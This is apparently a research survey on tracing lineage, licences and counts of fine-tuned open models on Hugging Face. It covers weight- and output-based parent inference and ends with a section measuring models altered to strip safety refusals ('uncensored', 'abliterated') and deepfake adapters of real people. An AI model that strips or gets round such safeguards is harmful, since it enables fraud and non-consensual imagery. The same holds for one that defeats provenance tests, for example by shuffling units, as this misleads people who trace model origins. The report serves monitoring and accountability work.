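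The test found siblings closer to each other than to their parent, which suggests that developers tend to change the same things in the same ways. Random changes would have moved each sibling away from the parent in its own direction, leaving the two siblings further from each other than from the parent. Five other versions of the test, some using the text of the model cards, gave the same general pattern.

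Part of the resemblance between siblings may come from how the Hub records models. Siblings can share a tag that names their parent, which the parent doesn't have, and they may share tags from the same training software. The test compares descriptions instead of weights, so it doesn't show that siblings behave alike. The main lesson for someone tracing risks is that a parent's page is a poor guide to its fine-tunes' pages, including the licences they list.

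### Licences that change along the way

A licence can require anyone who builds on a model to pass on certain conditions. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that they differed in about 48,000 (14.98 percent).

To see whether these licence changes had a direction, they noted which way the change usually went between each pair of the 20 most common licences, then looked for the order that best fitted all the pairs. The best order agreed with 132 of 140 pairs and 84 percent of individual changes. The licences for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which restrict how people may use those models, are mostly near the start, and Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, comes later.

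The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits some uses, such as creating pornography. Yet when a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these conditions. Some derivatives of models with a non-commercial Creative Commons licence are also released under MIT, which allows commercial use.

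The 84 percent isn't the share of changes that loosened the terms, because the order puts MIT before Apache 2.0, although both are permissive, and puts one non-commercial licence after both. Not every change is a breach, either, since a permissive licence often lets developers put their own terms on what they add. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern, for instance if people copy a model card template with "apache-2.0" already filled in.

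A derivative model's licence label isn't enough to establish what a user may do with the model, because an uploader generally can't grant rights that the original maker withheld. Anyone checking the obligations attached to a model should collect the licences of all its ancestors and read the strictest ones first.

### Shorter model cards

On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". If a maker warns in a model's card that it gives unreliable medical advice, a user of a third-generation fine-tune may never see the warning. A risk review therefore has to include the ancestors' cards as well.

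About a third of all models have no card. Laufer and colleagues found that missing cards are much more common among models with no recorded relatives. This is expected, because the `base_model` field is part of the card, so an uploader who writes no card has nowhere to declare a parent.

Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes strongly favor English. This may reflect what developers want to advertise more than what the model can do. A fine-tune whose card lists only English may still handle many of its parent's other languages, so a safety test in English alone could miss problems. The declared task also changes on 23 percent of links, so an analyst who searches for descendants within one task category will miss some.

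### How counting rules change the number of derivatives

*The ATOM Report* counts a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its declared parent is one of the language models the project tracks. It excludes copies in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers, because they would inflate the counts of small, popular models.

In the Heron family, these rules would count only two of the six derivatives, Heron-Clinic and Legal-Adapter, even if all six had enough downloads. The three GGUF copies don't count. Neither does Clinic-Notes, because its declared parent is Heron-Clinic, which is unlikely to be on a list of leading models.

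Excluding converted copies makes sense for measuring which models developers choose to adapt, but it is a poor choice for measuring how far a model's abilities have spread, because a GGUF copy can do nearly everything the original can and runs on cheaper hardware. The exclusion also matters more each month. According to 华尔街见闻, the number of repositories declaring the GGUF library grew by 464 percent in the first seven months of 2026, while the number of all model repositories grew by 21.5 percent. People download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice as often as GGUF versions of Gemma.

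Qwen's lead in June 2024 was probably false, because spam got past the five-download minimum that month. This undermines *The ATOM Report*'s own conclusion that Qwen became developers' first choice of base model "as early as June 2024". Meta then led in the second half of 2024, with a peak of 44 percent of new derivatives in August. Qwen's lasting lead is clear from May 2025, after which it had at least 40 percent of new derivatives.

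### Four counts of Qwen derivatives

Published figures for Qwen range from about 113,000 derivatives to more than 300,000, and one widely quoted figure is a percentage.

| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | February 2026 | Qwen's share of that month's new derivatives, under *The ATOM Report*'s rules |
| More than 113,000, or more than 200,000 "with tags" | Spring 2026 | Derivatives in Hugging Face's spring report |
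| 151,448 | August 2026 | Derivatives on the Hub, in Hugging Face's summer report |
| More than 300,000 | August 2026 | Alibaba's own figure |

The 69 percent is a share of one month's new models, so it shows what developers are choosing now. In the same month, Meta had 11 percent and all Chinese makers together had 70 percent, which leaves about 1 percent for DeepSeek, Moonshot and every other Chinese maker besides Alibaba. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that February, which may have made Qwen's share unusually high.

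The Hub total of 151,448, by contrast, includes everything still online from earlier years. It is 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times the figure for Llama alone, according to the summer report as quoted by Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm. That implies about 58,000 derivatives for Meta, including about 32,000 from Llama. Google has 82,506, a much stronger position than in *The ATOM Report*, where its Gemma models have about 10 percent of new derivatives. This is probably because the Hub total includes fine-tunes of older Google models such as BERT, which the ATOM project doesn't track.

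The spring and summer totals are reasonably consistent. The summer report gives a growth rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, the total would have been about 113,000 in January 2026, a plausible data cut-off for a report published in March.

The larger spring figure comes from a different counting rule. Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), a news summary, gives more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when tags are included, but doesn't explain the difference. The larger number may include models that mention Qwen in any tag or descend from it indirectly. Indirect descent could make a large difference. Hugging Face names Unsloth, which repackages models, as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Many models built on Unsloth's copies descend from Qwen but are counted as Unsloth's when only declared parents are used.

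Alibaba's figure is harder to assess. The statement in Fortune refers to derivatives of Qwen's "ecosystem", and CCPIT contrasts the figure with the number on "Hugging Face alone", which suggests the company included other platforms. Those platforms would need to hold about 150,000 derivatives, roughly as many as the Hub, if Alibaba used the narrower rule, and far fewer if it used the broader one. Unless Alibaba publishes its method, the 300,000 figure shouldn't appear in the same chart as the Hub's figures.

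### South Korean models built on Chinese ones

Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, studied 1,845 derivatives that South Korean accounts published on the Hub between January and August 2026. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reports that 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones. Qwen was the base for 864 of the derivatives, or 46.8 percent, and LG's Exaone, the leading Korean model, was the base for 171.

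The Chinese share rose from 1.2 percent in 2023 to 7.2 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. American models had 79.5 percent in 2023.

The three shares add up to the whole sample, so the sample doesn't seem to include models that Korean developers trained from scratch or uploaded without naming a parent. That makes the headline slightly too broad, since the study shows only which models Korean developers choose when they build on an existing model and name it. It also counts a student's experiment and a company's product equally.

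The same study surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies, and none reported using Chinese AI services, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, a Korean news article. The two results are compatible. Perhaps few of these companies publish models, and a company that buys a Korean product may not know that it runs on Qwen. The survey also asked about services, and a company might not count a downloaded model as one.

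A model's ancestry can have legal consequences for Korean developers. On 5 November 2026, Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base under a licence that excludes South Korea, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The restriction also covers derivatives and the model's outputs. Someone in Seoul could fine-tune an American developer's version, see only an Apache 2.0 label, and still be subject to Baidu's terms from two links further up the model tree.

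License terms also vary between models with nearly the same name. Later in November, Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview under Apache 2.0, with no regional limits. Tencent excluded South Korea from a preview of its Hy3 model in April, then released the final version under Apache 2.0 in July. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate contract before they sell access to the model, a condition Kimi K2 didn't have. A model tree therefore has to name the exact parent repository, because "ERNIE" or "Kimi" alone doesn't show which terms apply.

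Even an accurate tree can miss some of the ways one model depends on another, because none of the Hub's four relations describes a new model that borrows only one part of an existing one. Moon reports that Naver Cloud lost its place in South Korea's programme for homegrown AI models because it had used components from Qwen.

### Large American models with Chinese parents

Hugging Face's summer report found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantised copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻. The article doesn't give the exact share. American companies also released some original models of this size, including Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

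Conversions probably account for much of this result. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new repositories of all sizes in 2026, more than any other American organisation, and optimised many of them for their own chips. AMD uploaded many converted copies of very large models but no original model above 100 billion parameters. When a chipmaker converts a Chinese model to run on its hardware, it adds an American repository to the count without training anything new. Counting only fine-tunes would better show how far American developers depend on Chinese models for their own work, and might give a lower figure.

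The licences of large Chinese models make this kind of reuse easy. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 59 percent use Apache 2.0 and 22 percent use MIT. Among American models in the same size range, 29 percent use either licence, 41 percent have custom terms and 30 percent declare no licence. If a model in that last group is a converted copy, the original maker's terms still apply, and the user has to find them on the parent model's page.

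## Finding a model's parent when none is declared

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30 percent of models on the Hub named a parent. Researchers can often identify an undeclared parent by comparing weights, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. On real model families from the Hub, one such method identified the right parent about four times in five.

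### How many parents are missing

Some models name no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models in July 2026. If more than 70 percent still named no parent, over 2 million models had that field blank. Many of those are probably derivatives, but we can't tell how many from the blank fields alone.

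Even a card that describes a model's origin may not name its direct parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, analysed more than 800,000 models, using a language model to read the cards. About 60 percent had no card or a card with nothing useful about the model's origin. After checking 500 cards by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. The others often named only the original model at the top of the family, which makes family trees look flatter than they are.

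Some parents have also disappeared. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 models named as sources were no longer on the Hub. One of them, an upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references.

Most omissions are probably innocent, since many uploaders write no model card at all. But a developer who has broken a licence, or who wants credit for training an original model, has a reason to leave the parent field blank. Deliberate omissions are hard to count because they look the same as careless ones.

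### Clues in the files

The easiest place to look is `config.json`, which may contain a `_name_or_path` field recording the model that training started from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a procedure that reads this field first and uses the `base_model` tag if it is missing or incomplete. For some models, such as interneuronai's real_estate_listing_analysis_bart, the configuration file is the only record of a parent. The procedure treats both sources as unverified, and an uploader can edit either one.

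People can also look for a model's parent by hand. Longpre and colleagues had annotators check each model's card, repository and paper, and did not count a shared architecture or code as descent. This was practical for a few thousand popular models, but it would take far too long for two million.

### How weights reveal a family

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two laboratories that train the same architecture end up with very different numbers. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen measure the gap between models *u* and *v* by averaging over their *L* layers:

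d(u, v) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

Each layer's term in the sum is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, the square root of their summed squared differences. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links between two models in the tree.

Models made with adapters need a different distance measure. Merging an adapter into its base model changes the weights by a low-rank matrix, one whose rows can all be reconstructed from a few of them. The researchers therefore used the rank of the difference between two models' weights as the distance. When they used the ordinary distance, accuracy on one set of adapter-based models fell from 100 to 78 percent.

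Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, the researchers used kurtosis, a measure of how many values lie far from the average:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here *w* is a weight, μ is the average weight in its layer, and E means taking the average. A model's score is the sum over its layers. The score rose during broad initial training and fell during fine-tuning for a narrow task, so a parent should score higher than its fine-tuned child. The rule reverses for broad training, so the analyst has to know which kind of training took place.

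### A worked example with three models

Suppose that Heron, Heron-Clinic and Clinic-Notes are all on the Hub and none of them names a parent. An analyst measures these invented values:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Heron and Heron-Clinic | 2.0 |
| Heron-Clinic and Clinic-Notes | 1.4 |
| Heron and Clinic-Notes | 2.6 |

The kurtosis scores are 9.0 for Heron, 8.6 for Heron-Clinic and 8.1 for Clinic-Notes. The method adds a penalty to the distance of any link that runs from a lower score to a higher one. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance, which here is 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6.

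The analyst then looks for the minimum directed spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every model to a single root. Three models can form nine such trees, including these four:

| Tree | Distances | Penalties | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron → Heron-Clinic → Clinic-Notes | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Heron-Clinic → Heron, and Heron-Clinic → Clinic-Notes | 3.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Clinic-Notes → Heron-Clinic → Heron | 3.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
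| Heron → Heron-Clinic, and Heron → Clinic-Notes | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

The first tree has the lowest total of all nine, and it is correct. If the scores of Heron and Heron-Clinic were swapped, the tree with the lowest total would make Heron a child of its own fine-tune, but all three models would still be in the right family.

An unrelated model such as Plover might be at a distance of 40 from all three. The algorithm would still attach it to one of them, because a spanning tree has to include every model. The analyst therefore has to group the models by distance first and build a separate tree for each group.

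### From test families to real ones

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tested the method mainly on more than 500 image models that they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew every parent. A link counted as correct only if both the pair and the direction were right. Accuracy was 94 percent for full fine-tunes and 96 to 100 percent for adapters. In families that mixed the two, it was 90 percent within each tree but 83 percent for the whole collection. For the grouping step, the researchers supplied the number of families, which an analyst working on the Hub wouldn't know.

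The method did much worse on real models. For the model atlas, a proposed map of all public models and the links between them, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues tested it on three families from the Hub, along with a new method of their own:

| Family | Guess the most common parent | 2024 method | Atlas method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15% | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37% | 51% | 85% |

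In the Llama family, the 2024 method was less accurate than guessing the same parent for every model. Real repositories contain exact copies, quantised copies and merges, which were mostly missing from the model families used in the original tests. Two models trained from the same parent with nearly the same settings can also be closer to each other than to that parent.

The atlas method still starts from weight distances, but it replaces kurtosis with rules based on how people use the Hub. It processes models in order of upload date, since the parent was the earlier upload in 99.73 percent of more than 400,000 documented links. It assumes that quantised copies have no children, which was true of 99.41 percent of them. It keeps only one model from each set of identical models as a possible parent. For merges, it uses the parents that the merging software listed in the model card.

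A developer may save several versions during one training run, each continuing from the one before, or train several from the same parent with different settings. The method also has to distinguish these two cases. If the models closest in weights are also closest in upload time, it links them in a chain. Otherwise, it looks for a shared parent among the oldest close relatives.

The rule about quantised copies matters most for Llama. Without it, accuracy falls from 80 to 37 percent, because a quantised copy is almost as close to the original's fine-tunes as the original is. Other rules help less, and the one for identical models slightly lowers accuracy on Stable Diffusion.

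These results were scored against declared parents, so if an uploader named the wrong parent, the method is marked wrong for finding the right one. Models with a declared parent may also be easier to trace, so accuracy could be lower for models without one. The false creation date of 2 March 2022 on older repositories would also make the upload-date rule less reliable for early models.

A more complete tree can change which models look important. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues propose adding the downloads of all of a model's descendants to the model's own. For half of the models with children, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. The total is useful for tracing a flaw or a licence condition, but it counts a person twice if they download both a base model and its adapter.

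### Testing whether two models are independent

A tree-building method must choose a parent for every model except the root. Disputes over a model's origin usually start with the simpler question of whether two models share any weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats this question as a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models started from separate random weights. The p-value is the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

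The test works because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models trained separately are therefore unlikely to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tune normally keeps its parent's order.

The test pairs each unit in one model with its best match in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With only ten units, two independently trained models would match in perfect order by chance about once in 3.6 million cases. Real layers have thousands of units, so even an imperfect match can be overwhelming evidence that two models are related. The test measures the agreement with a rank correlation and combines the results from all layers.

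Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the software to store, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. The unrelated pairs had ordinary values, such as 0.60 for Llama 2 and the first Llama. The test also linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2, despite another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of Llama 2's own total.

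An ordinary p-value threshold would be useless for searching the whole Hub. Erfan and colleagues found 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, which form about 4.8 billion pairs. If nearly all of those pairs were unrelated, a threshold of 0.01 would produce about 48 million false positives. A far stricter threshold solves this problem and should miss few related models, because those in the tests had extremely low p-values.

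Someone can easily defeat the basic test by shuffling a fine-tuned model's units, which reorders the weights without changing the output. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that uses two tables of weights in each layer. The units must be in the same order in both tables for the model to work. The test matches the two models' units using the first table, matches them again using the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree.

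The second test still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained layers from scratch, one at a time. Across 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, although they are not exact p-values. One result was 0.027 for two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights, which is another reason not to use the customary threshold of 0.05.

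This test can also compare parts of models with different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. A similar check might help in cases like Naver Cloud's, where a new model contains components from an existing one. But neither test shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

### The origin of Miqu-70B

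Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with Llama 2 70B and again got a p-value too small to store. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2, so the shared architecture can't explain the match.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had acknowledged in 2024 that the company retrained Miqu from Llama 2. If Mistral had instead claimed to have trained Miqu from scratch, the test would have been strong evidence against that claim. The test would not have shown whether Mistral started from Llama 2 itself or from somebody else's fine-tune, or whether Mistral had permission. Answering those questions would require release dates, training records and the licence.

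### Proving a claimed parent

A company may suspect that someone has fine-tuned its model without permission, or a developer may falsely claim to have made the parent of a popular model. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, published in January, propose a check for both situations. It starts by building a third model out of the difference between the other two:

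θ_difference = θ_initial + θ_parent − θ_child

Here θ is a model's weights, and θ_initial is the parent's weights before training. The third model represents what fine-tuning changed. The researchers give all three models the same inputs and convert their responses into lists of numbers. If the claimed relationship is real, the parent's list should roughly equal the sum of the other two.

Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models, even after attempts at disguise. However, their theorem shows only that this agreement is necessary for parentage. A failed check therefore counts against a claim of parentage, but a successful one doesn't prove it without evidence that unrelated models rarely pass.

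The check also requires a trusted authority that can obtain both models' weights, the parent's initial weights and a set of test inputs. That might work in a lawsuit between two companies, but it is less suitable for routine tracking because developers seldom publish initial weights and the Hub has no authority that verifies parentage.

### When only the outputs are available

If a company offers a fine-tuned model only through a programming interface, outsiders can't compare its weights with those of a suspected parent. They can still prompt both models with the same texts and count how often the two predict the same next token. In 2025, Nikolic and colleagues turned this into a provenance test that compares the level of agreement with that of control models known to be unrelated, because any two competent models will often agree.

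A test that compares models' outputs needs controls. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two unrelated models did. Agreement between outputs is also the same in both directions, so the test can suggest that two models are related but can't show which is the parent.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a way to recover the direction of descent between models. The method needs the probability that a model assigns to each token of a given answer, which some interfaces provide. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probabilities of that task's training answers, and models later fine-tuned from the result tend to inherit the increase. A model and its true parent should therefore differ clearly on only one task.

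Suppose that the hospital trained Heron-Clinic on discharge letters, and someone then trained Clinic-Notes on note summaries. The average log-probability of the correct answers might change as follows:

| Possible parent of Clinic-Notes | Change on letters | Change on summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Heron-Clinic | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The score is the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the size of the largest loss, whichever is greater. Heron-Clinic has the higher score because it differs from Clinic-Notes on only one task. The method calculates a score for every ordered pair and chooses the tree with the highest total.

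Ogawa and colleagues tested two versions on 25 small trees that they had built from Llama and Qwen models, most with seven models each:

| Method | Correct parents, using the training examples | Correct parents, using similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every model is a child of the root | 32% | 32% |
| Agreement between outputs, with the root known | 62% | 51% |
| Task sets | 84% | 50% |
| Scores for each pair | 74% | 56% |

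The task-set version lists the tasks on which each model has improved over the root model, then looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. It was the most accurate version when given the actual training examples, but an outsider rarely has those. When given similar examples instead, both versions were right only about half the time.

Comparing weights worked much better than comparing outputs. The researchers recovered every link in every tree from the distances between models' weights, though these distances did not show which model in each linked pair was the parent. Comparing weights is therefore the better method for downloadable models, and output-based methods are best kept for models available only through an interface.

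### Where the assumptions fail on a real hub

Ogawa and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the root and all the tasks used in fine-tuning, that there are no merges, and that no intermediate model is missing. The Hub meets none of these conditions reliably. Missing intermediate models, which their makers deleted or never published, are also a problem for methods based on weights. If the hospital had kept Heron-Clinic private, the analyst would see only Heron and Clinic-Notes, at a distance of 2.6, and would probably record them as parent and child. Clinic-Notes does descend from Heron, so the link would be good enough for tracing a flaw in Heron's weights, but not for finding out who made each change.

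Merges are harder to trace. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen averaged pairs of unrelated image models, fine-tuned the results and identified both parents every time. One merge had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent, 0.19 to the other and about zero to an unrelated model, so even the weaker signal was clear. Most merges of language models probably combine related models, as in the merge of the hospital's and the law firm's versions of Heron. All the possible parents then resemble both the merge and one another, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method could tell them apart.

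Fetching and storing the weights is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time, since a single language model can take up many gigabytes. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen compared one layer of 10,000 small image models in about five minutes on an ordinary processor. Computing time grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 2.94 million would take about 300 days, and comparing the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads would take about eight hours. Sorting models by architecture first would avoid most of the comparisons. The atlas method reduces the work further by comparing only 100 randomly chosen units per model.

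Errors build up along a chain of inferred parents, as they do with declared ones. If each link is 80 percent likely to be right and errors are independent, a chain of three links is fully correct only about half the time. Analysts should store inferred parents in a separate column from declared ones, along with the method and date, and publish derivative counts with and without the inferred links.

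### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn many of the teacher's abilities without copying any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues' tests classify a student and teacher as independent if they started from separate random weights, however closely the student imitates the teacher.

Comparing weights would place DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B in Meta's family and miss its link to its teacher, DeepSeek's R1. The Hub's four relations don't cover that link either. R1 is in this model's name, but another developer could distil a model under an unrelated name and leave no sign of the teacher in the weights.

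Some distilled models share weights with their teachers. Zhu and colleagues found a clear match between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 with their test, so a model with "distilled" in its name may still have inherited weights from its teacher. Output-based tests might detect a student's resemblance to its teacher, but similar training data could also cause some of that resemblance. The teacher can also be a closed model, whose abilities may then appear in downloadable models even though its weights never left the company.

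## Counting models altered to remove safeguards

Most developers train a language model to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud, before they release its weights. Other people can then download the model, alter it to refuse less, and upload the result. Some people adapt image models to depict a particular real person, usually without consent. Monitors count these derivatives by searching for labels that suggest such changes, tracing which models were derived from which, and testing how models behave. The largest counts are about 12,000 repositories of altered language models on the Hub and 34,000 models of real people on Civitai, a hub for image generation.

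### Searching names, tags and model cards

Uploaders usually want people to find an altered model, so they put a word such as "uncensored" in its name or tags. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched model names, tags and model cards on the Hub for 18 such terms and kept only models that generate text. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. One of the terms was "roleplay", which also describes ordinary storytelling models, so some of the 8,608 probably never had their safeguards removed.

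*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) is the newest count and covers repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything from 15 known producers. GPT-5 then classified the 17,727 results and rejected 30 percent as false hits. That left 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Excluding the datasets, these made up less than half a percent of the models on the Hub at the time. 10a Labs did not compare GPT-5's decisions with human ones, so the error rate is unknown.

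### Following base models and datasets

Some altered models have no word on their page that reveals the change. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, describe one whose card did not mention safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful material. They therefore built a graph linking 17,104 models to their parent models and to 1,309 datasets. Using 1,218 models labelled as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, they trained a neural network to classify the rest from their descriptions and their neighbours in the graph. As of July 2025, it had classified 11,598 models as uncensored.

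This method makes mistakes too. The network wrongly flagged Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had trained for safety, because its card warns about unpredictable outputs.

The count also includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without any. Seven original releases in the count, from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, together have about 73 million downloads. That is roughly 40 percent of the total implied by the study's average of 15,461 downloads per model. A count of models altered to remove safeguards should leave out all seven.

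The three studies use different counting rules, so their totals can't be combined to show growth over time. Trends within a single study are more useful. 10a Labs found that Chinese models were the base for 1 percent of new altered repositories in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share rose from 16.6 percent before March 2025 to 32.1 percent afterward.

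### What search errors do to an estimate

The precision of a search is the share of flagged models that really are altered. Its recall is the share of all altered models that it flags. Together they give a corrected total:

estimated total = flagged models × precision / recall

Lin and colleagues tested a keyword search on their labelled models and reported a precision of 82.6 percent and a recall of 74.2 percent. Suppose a search of 10,000 invented repositories flags 500:

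| Precision | Recall | Altered models among the 500 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| 82.6% | 74.2% | 413 | 557 |
| 69.7% | 74.2% | 349 | 470 |
| 82.6% | 40% | 413 | 1,033 |

At the reported rates, the corrected total is only 11 percent above the raw count, because false hits and misses partly cancel. The list itself is much less reliable, since it contains 87 ordinary models and omits 144 altered ones. The third row uses the share of search results that GPT-5 accepted in 10a Labs' study. The last row shows that the total could double if many uploaders avoid the usual words.

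A search can be much less precise on a real hub than on a test set. Half of the models in the test set were uncensored, so the reported rates imply that the search wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the other models. If only 500 of the 10,000 repositories were altered, the same search would flag 371 of them and about 1,485 unaltered ones, giving a precision of 20 percent.

The published rates may also be averages over uncensored and safety-trained models, rather than rates for uncensored models alone. The recall equals the search's overall accuracy, 74.18 percent, which happens when researchers average recall over both groups. If the rates are averages, the search probably found nearly every uncensored model but also flagged about half of the safety-trained ones, perhaps because their cards discuss unsafe content.

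Checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged repositories is safer because it measures the errors directly. Estimating how many altered models were missed takes a large sample because such models are rare. If an analyst checks 200 of the 9,500 unflagged repositories and finds two altered models, the best estimate is 95 misses, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 340. None of the three studies reports such a check.

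### Testing a sample's behaviour

Labels show only what an uploader claims. To check them, researchers send a model requests that it should refuse and compare its answers with those of unaltered models. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts, with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and Sokhansanj agreed on whether the model had complied in 99.7 percent of 300 sampled responses. The altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. The choice of models favoured large, recent ones from different families, so the test doesn't show how many of the 8,608 labels are accurate.

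Lin and colleagues tested 106 models with 55 harmful prompts. Models classified as uncensored answered 69.3 percent of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23.1 percent for the others. They report that all 84 models in the uncensored group proved to be uncensored, but only 48 of these seem to come from a random draw, and the rest are related base models. The answer rate counts any reply without a known refusal phrase, even nonsense, but separate harmfulness scores showed a similar gap.

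A comparison between a model and its altered copy can fail because of prompt formatting rather than the weights. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares two models with altered copies labelled "abliterated", a common term for models that no longer refuse. Results on six sensitive prompts supported the labels, since the originals refused nearly all of them and the altered copies refused at most 17 percent. But in an early run, one altered copy received garbled instructions because its repository formatted prompts differently. Testers should check that both models receive exactly the same text.

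### Image models of real people

On Civitai, uploaders add the tag "Celebrity" to models that depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models with this tag, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) instead used a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's metadata and found 33,804 flagged adapters in January 2025, or 15.3 percent of all adapters on the site. The two totals are close, which makes a large error in either less likely, but neither study checks how far the two lists overlap.

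Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux, and labelled each by hand. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 percent of these targeted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face only 197. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the researchers included only adapters with at least 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai, but used a minimum of ten downloads a month on Hugging Face.

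### Removed models that reappear

In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had already organised to save the models, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. At least one in ten of the deleted models may therefore have reappeared on Hugging Face alone.

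The copies had names such as "Test model", so a search for the people they depict would have missed them. The journalist found them by checking Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models against an index that the uploaders kept. The list included each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so a monitor that records a file's hash before the file is removed can recognise exact copies later. Any change to the file, including quantisation, produces a different hash, and the monitor then has to compare weights.

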